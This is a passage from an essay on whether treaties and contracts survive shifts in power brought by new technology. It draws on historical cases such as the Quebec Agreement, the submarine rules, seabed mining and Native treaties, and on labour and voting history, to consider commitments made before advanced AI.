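Flexibility could make things worse for B. If A becomes much stronger before the parties fill the gaps, it may be able to fill them in its own favour. A rigid promise of 50% at least gives B a clear number to insist on. O'Keefe accepts that a party whose bargaining position has worsened may get worse terms than it could have had at the start.

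Contract terms can be flexible without allowing either party to renegotiate. If A and B agree in advance that an arbitrator will decide what counts as "computing capacity", the arbitrator is working out what A already promised. Becoming more powerful gives A no legal right to a more favourable definition.

Renegotiation is more dangerous, because the result depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. O'Keefe suggests using the contract to change those amounts, for instance by making the stronger party pay heavily if they reach no agreement. In the earlier Nash split example, A could make 70 alone and B only 10, so they settled on 80–20. If A had to pay B 30 whenever talks failed, each would get 40 without a deal, and they would settle on 50–50.

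In general, A's payment has to equal half the difference between the two outside options. This number is hard to know decades in advance, and setting it too high gives B the advantage instead. With a payment of 50, A's outside option would be 20 and B's would be 60, so B could demand 70 of the 100. The parties could reduce the risk of error by having an arbitrator calculate the payment at the time. Like the compensation owed to the mining company, the payment has no effect unless A expects to have to make it.

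Rigid terms can be exploited too. If a treaty has a fixed list of resources to be shared, A can escape it by getting rich from something not on the list. So it seems best to fix the terms A would most want to change and leave open those that nobody can specify yet. For example, A and B could permanently fix their shares at 50% each and let a tribunal decide which new resources to include. An option that B can exercise without A's consent is also fairly safe. The riskiest arrangement is a bare promise to talk again later, because it doesn't protect B if A refuses to compromise.

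If A is likely to become strong enough to choose the arbitrators or ignore them, B may do better to take a smaller benefit immediately.

### Staged terms and the Antarctic Treaty

States have used a similar approach in Antarctica. Twelve of them signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, when seven had claims to parts of the continent and some of those claims overlapped. The treaty reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes and let states keep their existing claims. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, so a country that builds more bases than its rivals doesn't gain a better legal title.

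The treaty also let any of its main decision-making members call a review conference from 1991, thirty years after it took effect, but none did. That year they signed a protocol that banned mining, after Australia and France had rejected an earlier plan to regulate it. The protocol can itself be reviewed from 2048, fifty years after it took effect. Even then, the states cannot lift the ban unless they have binding rules on mining to replace it.

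People sometimes mistakenly describe these dates as expiry dates. The existing terms continue if nobody calls a review or if a review ends in disagreement. A state that wants change therefore has to persuade the others, which makes the arrangement much safer for weaker states than Forethought's example of a deal that covers only twenty years.

If a review conference approves an amendment to the 1959 treaty and the amendment has not taken effect within two years, any party can give notice to withdraw and leave two years later. A powerful state with enough allies to win the vote could threaten to withdraw to put pressure on the states that refused to ratify.

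These terms have not yet faced a hard test in Antarctica. Mining there would be extremely expensive, and no state has become able to take the continent's resources for itself at little cost. A treaty between A and B would also lack the many other members whose votes make the Antarctic terms difficult to change, so A and B would probably need an independent tribunal to guard against easy changes.

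## Treaties overtaken by technology

No technology has yet made Antarctica worth seizing, so the Antarctic Treaty has not been tested in that way. Other agreements have come closer to such a test. Britain and the United States promised to share atomic energy before anyone had built a bomb, and the naval powers promised to protect merchant crews before aircraft and radar made it extremely dangerous for submarines to do so. Most of the world agreed to share deep-seabed minerals before anyone could mine them at a profit. The United States promised land and fishing rights to Native nations shortly before railways and industrial fishing reached them.

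### The atomic partnership

In the summer of 1941 Britain had a more urgent and better organised atomic programme than the United States. Its scientists had just set out the steps for building a uranium bomb, and that autumn President Roosevelt suggested a joint project. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes a cool British response. The British thought they were ahead, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, did not want even a trusted neighbour to own the only plant that could make the material for a bomb.

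A year later Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had started the Manhattan Project. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". Britain, which had turned down a partnership when it had the most to offer, was now asking for one with almost no alternative. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, counts three promises by Roosevelt to share the research. Nobody wrote down the first, in June 1942, and American officials went on withholding information after the second, in May 1943.

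The third was the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed that August. It had five main terms:

- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give anyone else information about it except by mutual consent.
- Britain would accept whatever post-war commercial terms the American president considered fair.
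- The two countries would exchange scientific research fully, but would make ad hoc arrangements for information about designing and running large plants.

The distinction between research and plants mattered later because Britain had plenty of scientists but no experience of building plants. The agreement's duration was also unclear. The consent clause has no end date, but the preamble refers to "our common safety in the present War".

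Churchill got a clearer promise in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, where the two men initialled a short aide-mémoire, a written record of their conversation. It said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, the United States could not end the partnership without British consent.

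According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this. But according to a handwritten note on the British copy, Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, received a copy to pass on to Cherwell, so somebody may have known. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

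The United States honoured the consent clause during the war. On 4 July 1945 a British field marshal told the Combined Policy Committee, the body that oversaw the partnership, that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Britain's official historians later treated this as a formality, reasoning that Britain was too weak to object. Hymans (2009) argues in *Britain and Hiroshima* that this explanation overlooks Churchill's part. Churchill kept the project secret from nearly all his ministers and service chiefs, and when Anderson asked him to tell more of them, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, was worried enough to approach Stimson on his own initiative about giving Japan 48 hours' warning. It is hard to say how much force the veto had, because Churchill never tried to use it.

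### How Britain lost its veto

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then asked for help with the reactors it planned to build to make plutonium. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, summarises the quarrel that followed. President Truman told Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, that he had understood the phrase to cover basic science, not the design of plants. Attlee held that Britain had given up its own wartime work for the common project and was entitled to help. He also complained that the Americans cooperated on uranium supplies, where they benefited, but much less on information. He asked the Canadian prime minister to support his reading of the memorandum, but Canada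 avoided giving any interpretation, according to a letter in State Department files (1946).

Truman's reading had some basis in the Quebec Agreement, which also treated research and plants differently, but his reading is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park paper. American negotiators had another reason to hesitate. Article 102 of the new United Nations Charter required states to register their treaties, so a new secret agreement might not have stayed secret.

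In August 1946, Congress outlawed atomic cooperation with other countries by passing the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. Congress did not know that a president had promised this cooperation in the Quebec Agreement, which it learned of only in 1947. One of the act's stated aims was to share industrial information abroad once "effective and enforceable safeguards" against military use existed. Until then, passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty. McMahon's original bill had been more open, but Brown notes that news of a Soviet spy network in Canada helped those who wanted secrecy.

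Two leading senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were disturbed to find that Britain had a veto over the American bomb. The two countries were also splitting new uranium supplies equally, so Britain had built up a stockpile of about 3,250 tons while the American programme was running short. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a meeting with the senators in November 1947, at which Vandenberg said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the coming negotiations failed. Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, and Britain badly needed the money.

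The negotiations ended in January 1948 with a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the British had arrived with Cabinet orders not to ship any uranium. They eventually agreed to give up most of their stockpile, and the United States would also get all the uranium the Belgian Congo produced for the next two years. The two sides would exchange information in nine areas, though Lovett expected the United States to learn more than it gave. Britain lost the consent clause, but it was also freed from the clause that had let the American president set the terms for its atomic industry.

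This was renegotiation under pressure, though it is not clear how much was needed. Lovett credited a frank discussion of Western security and did not mention aid. British ministers also feared the Soviet Union, so they had their own reasons to want a strong American arsenal. But they must have known that the senators who disliked the agreement would soon vote on the aid.

Britain nearly regained some say over the bomb in December 1950. Attlee had flown to Washington after a remark by Truman raised fears that the United States might use it in the Korean War. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) records that Truman promised not to consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, and Truman said no, because writing down a man's word would not make it any better. The next day, Lovett reminded Truman how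 strongly Congress had objected to the Quebec clause, and the public statement expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own.

Full cooperation returned only in 1958. By then Britain had tested both an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb, and the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had made Americans feel vulnerable. Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress in building its own weapons. The two countries then signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force. Britain recovered much of what Roosevelt had promised, but only after developing the bomb without American help.

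### Was power the main cause?

The best evidence for secrecy as the cause comes from Churchill. According to Hansard, he told Parliament on 14 April 1954 that he had shown Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952, and that McMahon had said Congress would not have passed the 1946 Act if it had known about the agreement. This may be true, but Churchill was not a neutral witness, and McMahon had since died. Secrecy could explain the 1946 Act, but it can't explain why Britain lost its veto in 1948, because other senators had learned of the agreement in 1947 and wanted to get rid of it.

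The change of leaders seems less important. Truman had not made Roosevelt's promises, and Attlee had known nothing about the bomb until he took office, but American officials were already withholding information while Roosevelt was alive. When Churchill returned to power in 1951, he expected to recover the old partnership, but even Eisenhower's election in 1952 produced few practical benefits for several years.

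The agreement's legal status was doubtful. Lovett called the wartime deals "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status". Churchill told Parliament (Hansard, 13 April 1954) that the question of ratification had not arisen in either country because the agreement had to stay secret. But the UK Parliament's record of the *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists it as a treaty in force from the day of signing, and the United States later printed it in its own treaty series. Informality alone does not explain the agreement's failure. The 1948 arrangement was just as informal, but the United States kept it going for years because the terms suited it.

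*Memorandum of Conversation, by the Counselor of the Department of State (MacArthur)* records that the British ambassador, Sir Roger Makins, privately thought the promises had expired with the war. This reading works fairly well for the Quebec Agreement but not for the Hyde Park paper, which expressly covered the period after Japan's defeat. Makins also warned that Churchill was still brooding over what he saw as American betrayal.

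The shift in power is the best single explanation, because Britain got little when it had little to offer and much more once it had built its own weapons. Kimball similarly sees the McMahon Act as more a symptom than a cause, since American leaders no longer thought of Britain as an equal partner in running the world. But power does not explain everything. The first Soviet atomic test in 1949 gave the United States a stronger reason to work with Britain, yet talks collapsed a few months later when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

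### Submarines and merchant crews

Under the traditional rules of naval war, a warship had to make a merchant ship's crew safe before sinking the ship. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied this rule to submarines. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was close enough to make them safe. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but this article had no time limit. A protocol repeated it in November 1936, and Germany joined within weeks.

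The governments knew that German submarines had sunk merchant ships without warning in the First World War, which was one of the main reasons the United States entered it. But they underestimated, or chose to ignore, how dangerous the rule would be to follow. A submarine of that period was hard to attack underwater but fragile on the surface, and it had almost no room for prisoners. If it surfaced to stop a merchant ship, a single gun on the ship could sink the submarine. The ship could also radio for help, and aircraft, later with radar, could arrive before the ship's crew had finished getting into the lifeboats.

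The rule began to fail on 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, when a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and to ram them if they could. Germany used these measures to justify relaxing its own orders, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines could sink ships on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war.

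A submarine captain who tried to rescue survivors took a serious risk. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the British troopship *Laconia*, discovered that the ship was carrying many Italian prisoners, and began a rescue. The captain broadcast his position and promised not to attack any ship that came to help. An American bomber attacked the submarine while it had survivors on deck and lifeboats in tow. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, then forbade his crews to rescue survivors.

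After the war, Dönitz's lawyers told the Nuremberg tribunal that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be so but did not think it changed the rule. They wrote that a captain who could not rescue the crew should let the merchant ship "pass harmless before his periscope". They did not hold Dönitz guilty for his attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that he had broken the 1936 protocol by sinking neutral ships without warning in the zones Germany had declared. They did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed in writing that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

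Both sides openly broke the rule, but it survived as law, and the protocol remains in force. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, keeps the duty to protect crews but sets out many ways a merchant ship can lose its protection, such as sailing in a convoy with enemy warships.

The submarine made the promise not to sink ships without warning burdensome for every navy that relied on submarines, rather than making one party dominant. As a result, the threat that the other side would also break the rule no longer deterred anyone. Each side used the other's violations to excuse its own. If only one navy had wanted to sink ships without warning, retaliation might have worked much better.

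### The minerals of the deep seabed

Parts of the ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In the 1960s some experts expected whoever could collect them to make a fortune. Poorer countries feared that a few rich ones would take everything. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national borders the "common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none, with the United States voting in favour.

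The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into detailed rules. A new International Seabed Authority would control mining and share out the proceeds. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half to reserve for developing countries or for the *Enterprise*, its own mining company, so companies had no reason to put all the good ore in one half. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. If the Enterprise could not buy the equipment it needed on the open market, companies had to sell it their mining technology on fair commercial terms.

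The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Congress had already passed a law in 1980 that let American companies apply for their own seabed licences. The law also created a small tax on seabed mining and set aside the proceeds to be shared under a future treaty. The tax lapsed after ten years, during which no commercial mine operated.

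By 1993 enough states had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but nearly all of them were developing countries that lacked the technology to mine the seabed and the money to pay for the Authority. So in 1994 states agreed to drop the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the duty of governments to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The new agreement also gave the industrialised countries enough votes to block decisions. It kept the reserved areas and the principle of common heritage.

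No company was mining the seabed commercially when this happened, and falling metal prices had made mining less attractive than it had looked in the 1970s. The industrialised countries had bargaining power because everyone expected that they would eventually have the technology, and because the system could not work without them. They also prevailed partly because many governments had lost faith in central planning since 1982. Still, the case shows that a sharing agreement can lose some of its strongest terms before there is anything to share.

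The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. For three decades this made little practical difference. Then demand for battery metals grew, collecting machines improved, and US officials became worried about China's control of mineral supplies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 law. He also told them to study whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible. Five days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary for permission to mine in the Pacific. Other subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, already held exploration contracts with the Authority.

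In January 2026 the American agency that handles these applications finalised a rule that lets a company apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company quickly filed a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres, more than twice the mining area it first requested. The Authority had still not finished its own rules for commercial mining.

The legal dispute is whether the common heritage principle binds a state that never joined the convention. The United States treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The Authority and many of its members, including China, say that nobody may mine there outside the Authority's system. Some lawyers also argue that the United States must not act to defeat the purpose of the 1994 agreement, because it signed it. The United States never accepted the convention's sharing rules, so it has not broken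 them in the ordinary sense, and it is not leaving the convention. If American permits lead to large-scale mining, the sharing system will probably lose its effect, because the parties will keep it but little of the wealth will pass through it.

The convention does give them one useful source of leverage, because its members must not recognise rights to minerals mined outside the system. A company with a valid American permit could still struggle to find a foreign partner, smelter or customer willing to risk a lawsuit. This will matter less if the United States can process and use the metals at home.

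### Land promised to Native nations

In 1867 the United States made a treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche peoples at Medicine Lodge Creek in Kansas. It reserved almost three million acres for them in what is now Oklahoma. Under Article 12, no later sale of that land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. The Kiowa and Comanche agreed to stop opposing railways, and they kept the right to hunt south of the Arkansas River as long as there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase".

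The Kiowas' and Comanches' treaty right to hunt buffalo became useless within about a decade, although no one repealed it. Railways let hunters ship heavy hides east, and new tanning methods turned those hides into industrial leather. Hunters destroyed the southern herd by the end of the 1870s.

Settlers then wanted the reservation itself. In 1892 federal commissioners obtained 456 signatures for an agreement to divide part of it into family plots and open the rest to settlement. Kiowa leaders said that the interpreters had deceived them, and the Interior Department later told the Senate that the treaty required at least 479 signatures. Congress approved the agreement anyway in 1900, after changing its terms without seeking the tribes' consent.

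Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation, and that judges could not examine its motives and had to presume it had acted in good faith. The government could therefore release itself from its promise not to take the land without three-quarters of the signatures. By the time the court ruled, thousands of settlers had received farms through a government lottery.

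The court abandoned the presumption of good faith in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). It held that the government owed compensation for taking the Black Hills of South Dakota in 1877, in breach of a similar treaty. With interest, the award came to more than $100 million, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land.

### Fishing rights and the fish wheel

Promises about fishing fared better. In an 1855 treaty, the Yakama Nation gave up most of its land in present-day Washington State but kept the right to fish at its "usual and accustomed places", in common with other citizens. Canneries later created a huge market for salmon, and businesses installed *fish wheels*, which used the river's current to turn large scoops that lifted fish out of the water all day. The Winans brothers owned land beside one of the best fishing places on the Columbia River. They had state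 licences for their wheels and kept the Yakama out.

A lower court compared the fish wheel to a modern harvester replacing the sickle, and saw no reason why better equipment should be unlawful. In *United States v. Winans* (1905), the Supreme Court agreed that settlers did not have to fish with spears, but held that they could not use "a device which gives them exclusive possession of the fishing places". It also reasoned that the Yakama had always owned the fishing right and never sold it, rather than receiving it as a gift from the United States, so the right continued to bind whoever bought the land.

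The tribes still caught few fish after winning in 1905. For decades, Washington State restricted tribal fishing in the rivers while commercial boats caught most of the salmon at sea. By the 1960s, tribes in western Washington, which had similar treaties, were catching only a few per cent of the total. In 1974 the federal judge George Boldt ruled that the treaty phrase "in common with" entitled them to up to half of the harvestable fish. State officials and many fishermen resisted so strongly that the federal court had to take over much of the fishery's management. The Supreme Court upheld most of Boldt's ruling in 1979.

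Later judges also gave treaty fishers the kind of remedy that buffalo hunters in the 1870s lacked. Washington had built hundreds of road culverts that salmon could not swim through. A federal appeals court held that the right to take fish would mean little if the state could block the fish from reaching the fishing places, and ordered repairs. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2018, which left the order in place.

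In the 1830s, after forcing the Creek Nation out of the South-east, the United States promised it a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Railways, oil and settlement later transformed the area, which included most of Tulsa, and Oklahoma acted for a century as if the reservation no longer existed. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man whom the state had convicted of serious sexual offences, argued that it had no power to try him because the crimes took place on the reservation. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks but had never ended the reservation.

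The ruling in *McGirt* changed which courts could try certain crimes. It did not return any privately owned land to the Creeks, and in 2022 the Supreme Court gave Oklahoma back some of the criminal jurisdiction the state had lost. Congress could still abolish the reservation by saying so clearly, because the majority in *McGirt* accepted the central holding of *Lone Wolf* that Congress can break a treaty with a tribe.

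This helps explain why American courts have been much more willing to enforce the treaties against states and private parties than against Congress. Lone Wolf was trying to stop Congress. The Yakama were up against two businessmen, with the federal government suing on their side, and McGirt was up against a state. The courts did make Congress pay for some of what it took, but usually decades later.

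### Comparing the cases

The naval powers broke the submarine rules openly, but elsewhere the stronger party usually found a procedure that made the change look lawful. In 1948 the United States obtained Britain's consent to end the Quebec Agreement, because it had no withdrawal clause like the one the United States later used to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The industrialised countries negotiated a new seabed agreement, and Congress passed a statute to open the Kiowa and Comanche reservation. In the two negotiations, the weaker side also had reason to accept worse terms. Britain needed American aid, and developing countries needed a seabed system that rich countries would pay for.

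Clear drafting was not enough to keep a promise binding. The requirement for three-quarters of the signatures was very precise, but it failed because the party bound by it also had the final say on whether it still applied. Vague wording did badly too, as Attlee found with "full and effective cooperation". The fishing clause was short and fairly vague, but it held because independent judges interpreted it and could order a state government to obey.

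The weaker side sometimes recovered without a court. Britain regained atomic cooperation by building something the United States wanted. This took more than a decade, and it was possible because American scientists had not pulled so far ahead that British work became useless. A country that fell behind in an intelligence explosion might have no such chance. (None of these shifts led to a preventive war. The weaker parties were mostly allies or dependants with no hope of winning one, so they were nowhere near Powell's condition for fighting.)

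Technology was one of several causes in all four cases, which is especially clear with the Native nations. Disease, war, racism and the number of settlers would probably have put their land under severe pressure even without railways west of the Mississippi. The United States also treated them as subjects under its own law, which made its promises to them easier to break but later gave them access to its courts. Two rival great powers would not be vulnerable in the same way, and would not have the same recourse to courts.

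The cases also don't show how often such agreements fail. They were chosen because they are well known, and treaties usually become well known by collapsing or leading to a major lawsuit. The United States is a leading party in all of them, partly because its diplomatic archives and court records are unusually open. Agreements that hold attract less attention. For example, the 1925 ban on using poison gas mostly held between the main powers fighting in Europe during the Second World War, even though both sides had large stockpiles and were breaking the submarine rules at the same time.

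## Promises to workers, citizens and owners

Workers and citizens rarely have an army, so they must hold employers and governments to their promises by other means, such as voting, striking, rioting or refusing to pay taxes. A technology that makes their labour unnecessary could weaken most of these methods, even if laws and contracts stay the same.

Some political power comes from law, such as the right to vote. People also have power in practice when they can organise, fight or stop work. Different people often hold these two kinds of power. A crowd outside a palace may have no legal rights and still frighten the king into making promises.

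### Why elites extended the vote

Britain gave the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, though the First World War must account for part of the increase. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the poor had power in practice only occasionally, so the elite could not credibly promise to keep paying them once the danger had passed. The poor majority in the two economists' model of coups has the same problem making credible promises. On their account, the elite gave the vote to people who were likely to tax it because the vote gave the poor lasting legal power.

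Suppose four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 20 a year each, while the rich earn 420 each, so the average is 100. The highest workable tax rate is 50%, because above that people would switch to work the government can't tax. If the government taxes everyone at that rate and shares the money equally, each poor person ends up with 60. A revolution would destroy 60% of the economy and give the rest to the poor, who would have 50 each.

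The poor value next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, so 50 a year forever is worth 500 to them. A revolution is possible this year, and in each later year it is possible with probability q. The elite can respond in two ways:

- **Pay when threatened.** The poor get 60 this year. In later years they get 60 if they can threaten a revolution and 20 if they can't. This is worth at most 240 + 360q.
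- **Extend the vote.** The poor set the tax rate themselves and get 60 every year, which is worth 600.

If the threat of revolution returns one year in five, a policy of paying the poor only when they threaten to revolt is worth just 312 to them, so they would rather revolt. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it extends the vote. If the threat returns four years in five, the same policy is worth up to 528, and the elite can keep power by paying each time. The poor are therefore less likely to get the vote when they are well organised. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state.

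Voting may also have spread because elites changed their values, competed with each other for new supporters, or gave way to the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but they think fear of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. This fits the theory, but liberal ideas were also spreading between these countries at the time.

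In this model, the elite never shares anything again if the threat of revolution disappears for good before the poor can vote. If it disappears afterwards, redistribution continues, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away. They defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people is hard once political parties exist. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from what the excluded people might do in response, so a government with robot soldiers might find it easier to exclude them.

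### The cloth finishers and their statutes

English cloth workers had legal protections when machines arrived, but these helped them little. After weaving, skilled men raised the surface of woollen cloth with prickly plant heads called teasels and trimmed it with heavy shears. A machine called a *gig mill* could do the raising, but Parliament had banned gig mills in the 1550s. Other old statutes required long apprenticeships and limited the number of looms an employer could own.

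Employers had often ignored these laws. Around 1800 they began to install more gig mills, along with *shearing frames*, which mechanised the trimming. The workers raised money, hired lawyers and tried to have the statutes enforced. Some employers replied that the Tudor ban referred to a different machine. They also asked Parliament to repeal the laws. Parliament suspended them for a year in 1803, renewed the suspension annually and repealed them in 1809.

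The workers had few ways to resist. Most of them couldn't vote, and laws passed in 1799 and 1800 had made unions illegal. They also hadn't obtained the statutes by giving anything they could now withhold. In 1812 some of the Yorkshire finishers joined the Luddites, who attacked mills and smashed machines. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. Between 1806 and 1817 the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire reportedly rose from about 100 to more than 1,400, and by 1817 over a third of the men in the trade had no work.

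In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the finishers had legal protection but too little actual power to keep it. They could riot, but the government stood to lose less by putting down a riot than by giving in.

### The bargain on the docks

Dockworkers on the US West Coast got much more for accepting machines. Their union, led by Harry Bridges, controlled who worked on the docks and could close every major port from San Diego to Seattle. It had used this power to protect rules that slowed loading, such as limits on the weight of each load and minimum sizes for work gangs.

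In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union gave up many of these rules. In return, the employers agreed to pay about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. They also promised not to lay off fully registered workers because of the new methods. If mechanisation reduced the available work, those workers would still receive 35 hours' pay a week. The fund also paid for early retirement and for lump sums to men who retired after long service.

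The employers kept these promises, but the pay guarantee was never really tested because cargo grew so quickly, partly due to the Vietnam War, that there was plenty of work. When the parties renewed the deal in 1966, they shared out the unused guarantee money, dropped the guarantee and increased the retirement payments.

The timing was bad, because shipping containers spread rapidly over the next few years and employers moved some of the packing to inland warehouses with lower-paid workers. The dockworkers struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972 and won a new pay guarantee. So the original terms did not last once containers spread, but the union still had enough power to replace them.

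The deal's income guarantee also didn't cover casual workers or men who were not yet fully registered, and nobody promised the next generation the same number of jobs. The deal protected the people who already had the best jobs while their numbers fell through retirement.

The cloth finishers had only a law that someone else could repeal. The dockworkers had an exchange that took place over several years, in which employers paid into a fund as they gained from faster loading. If the employers had stopped paying in 1962, the union could have stopped the ships. That remedy would be of little use in a port that could run without dockworkers.

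### Hollywood's AI terms

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118, partly over AI. Under the writers' contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio can't generate a script and pay a writer only the lower fee for rewriting it. The studio must also tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material, and it can't force them to use AI.

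The actors' contract requires a studio to give an actor a reasonably specific description of how it intends to use a digital replica of them, and to get their consent, before using it. If the studio makes the replica while employing the actor on a film and uses it in that film instead of shooting more with the actor, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. The contract offers weaker protection against entirely synthetic performers. A studio that wants to use one in place of a human must notify the union and bargain over it, but the union can't veto its use.

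Unlike the docks agreement, neither contract guaranteed an income to members who lost work to new technology. The writers' contract also didn't settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and the guild only reserved its right to object.

The contracts expired on 1 May and 30 June 2026, so that year's negotiations reopened all the AI terms less than three years after the strikes. American labour law generally makes an employer maintain most terms after a contract expires, but only until the two sides reach a new deal or a genuine deadlock. AI video had also improved enormously since the strikes. Before its talks, SAG-AFTRA discussed a fee that studios would pay for using synthetic performers, nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Such a fee would give actors a share of what studios save by replacing them, while a consent rule protects only actors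 whom a studio wants to copy.

Like Forethought's twenty-year deal, these short contracts spare both sides from writing rules for tools that don't exist yet, but the unions may have less power each time they renegotiate. The terms also bind only the companies that signed. If audiences moved to films from AI companies with no union contract, the agreement would lose its effect even if the studios obeyed every clause.

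### When a government no longer needs its citizens

Governments also have practical reasons to look after the people they depend on. A state funded by taxes on workers gains from good schools and reliable courts, and one that expects a war needs soldiers.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what might happen if AI and robots ended this dependence. Elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many propose as an answer to mass unemployment. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

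He compares it with the fate of the samurai, whose skill with swords lost its value once conscripted peasants had rifles. Rifles made ordinary people more useful to the state, whereas robot soldiers would make them less useful.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also raises the concern that AI will reduce the incentive to care about people, but does not treat material poverty as the main danger. If growth is fast enough, even a little generosity could provide a great deal. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. That is about sixteen doublings, and the post describes a scenario in which the economy doubles every few months.

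Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, are more hopeful in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because the government would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to encourage hard work. They also argue that people can have power without being economically useful, since the ability to destroy things also gives people power and AI might spread it widely. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They don't recommend this, but hope society can find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say.

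This second argument seems weak. A system in which ordinary people could do that much damage would reward the most reckless of them and give the government a good excuse to watch everybody. *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's long reply to Trammell and Patel, also endorses the researcher Jan Kulveit's objection that if machines are better than humans at everything, they will be better at violence too, so human threats will stop working.

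A better reason for hope is that generosity would cost the ruler little. If output grew a thousandfold, a tax of 0.1% would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. A ruler who cared only slightly about the public might pay that. Mowshowitz agrees that a very small tax would be enough, but points out that payments to people with no leverage are charity. The ruler could stop paying at any time, like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but unlike in the model, the threat of revolution would never return.

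The timing matters a great deal. Nineteenth-century workers won the vote while elites still feared them. Most adults in rich democracies already have the vote, so they need to keep it. Habit and sincere belief in democracy might be enough to protect it for a long time, particularly if Acemoglu and Robinson underestimate how much changing values explain the spread of voting rights.

### Would anyone honour shares, savings and pensions?

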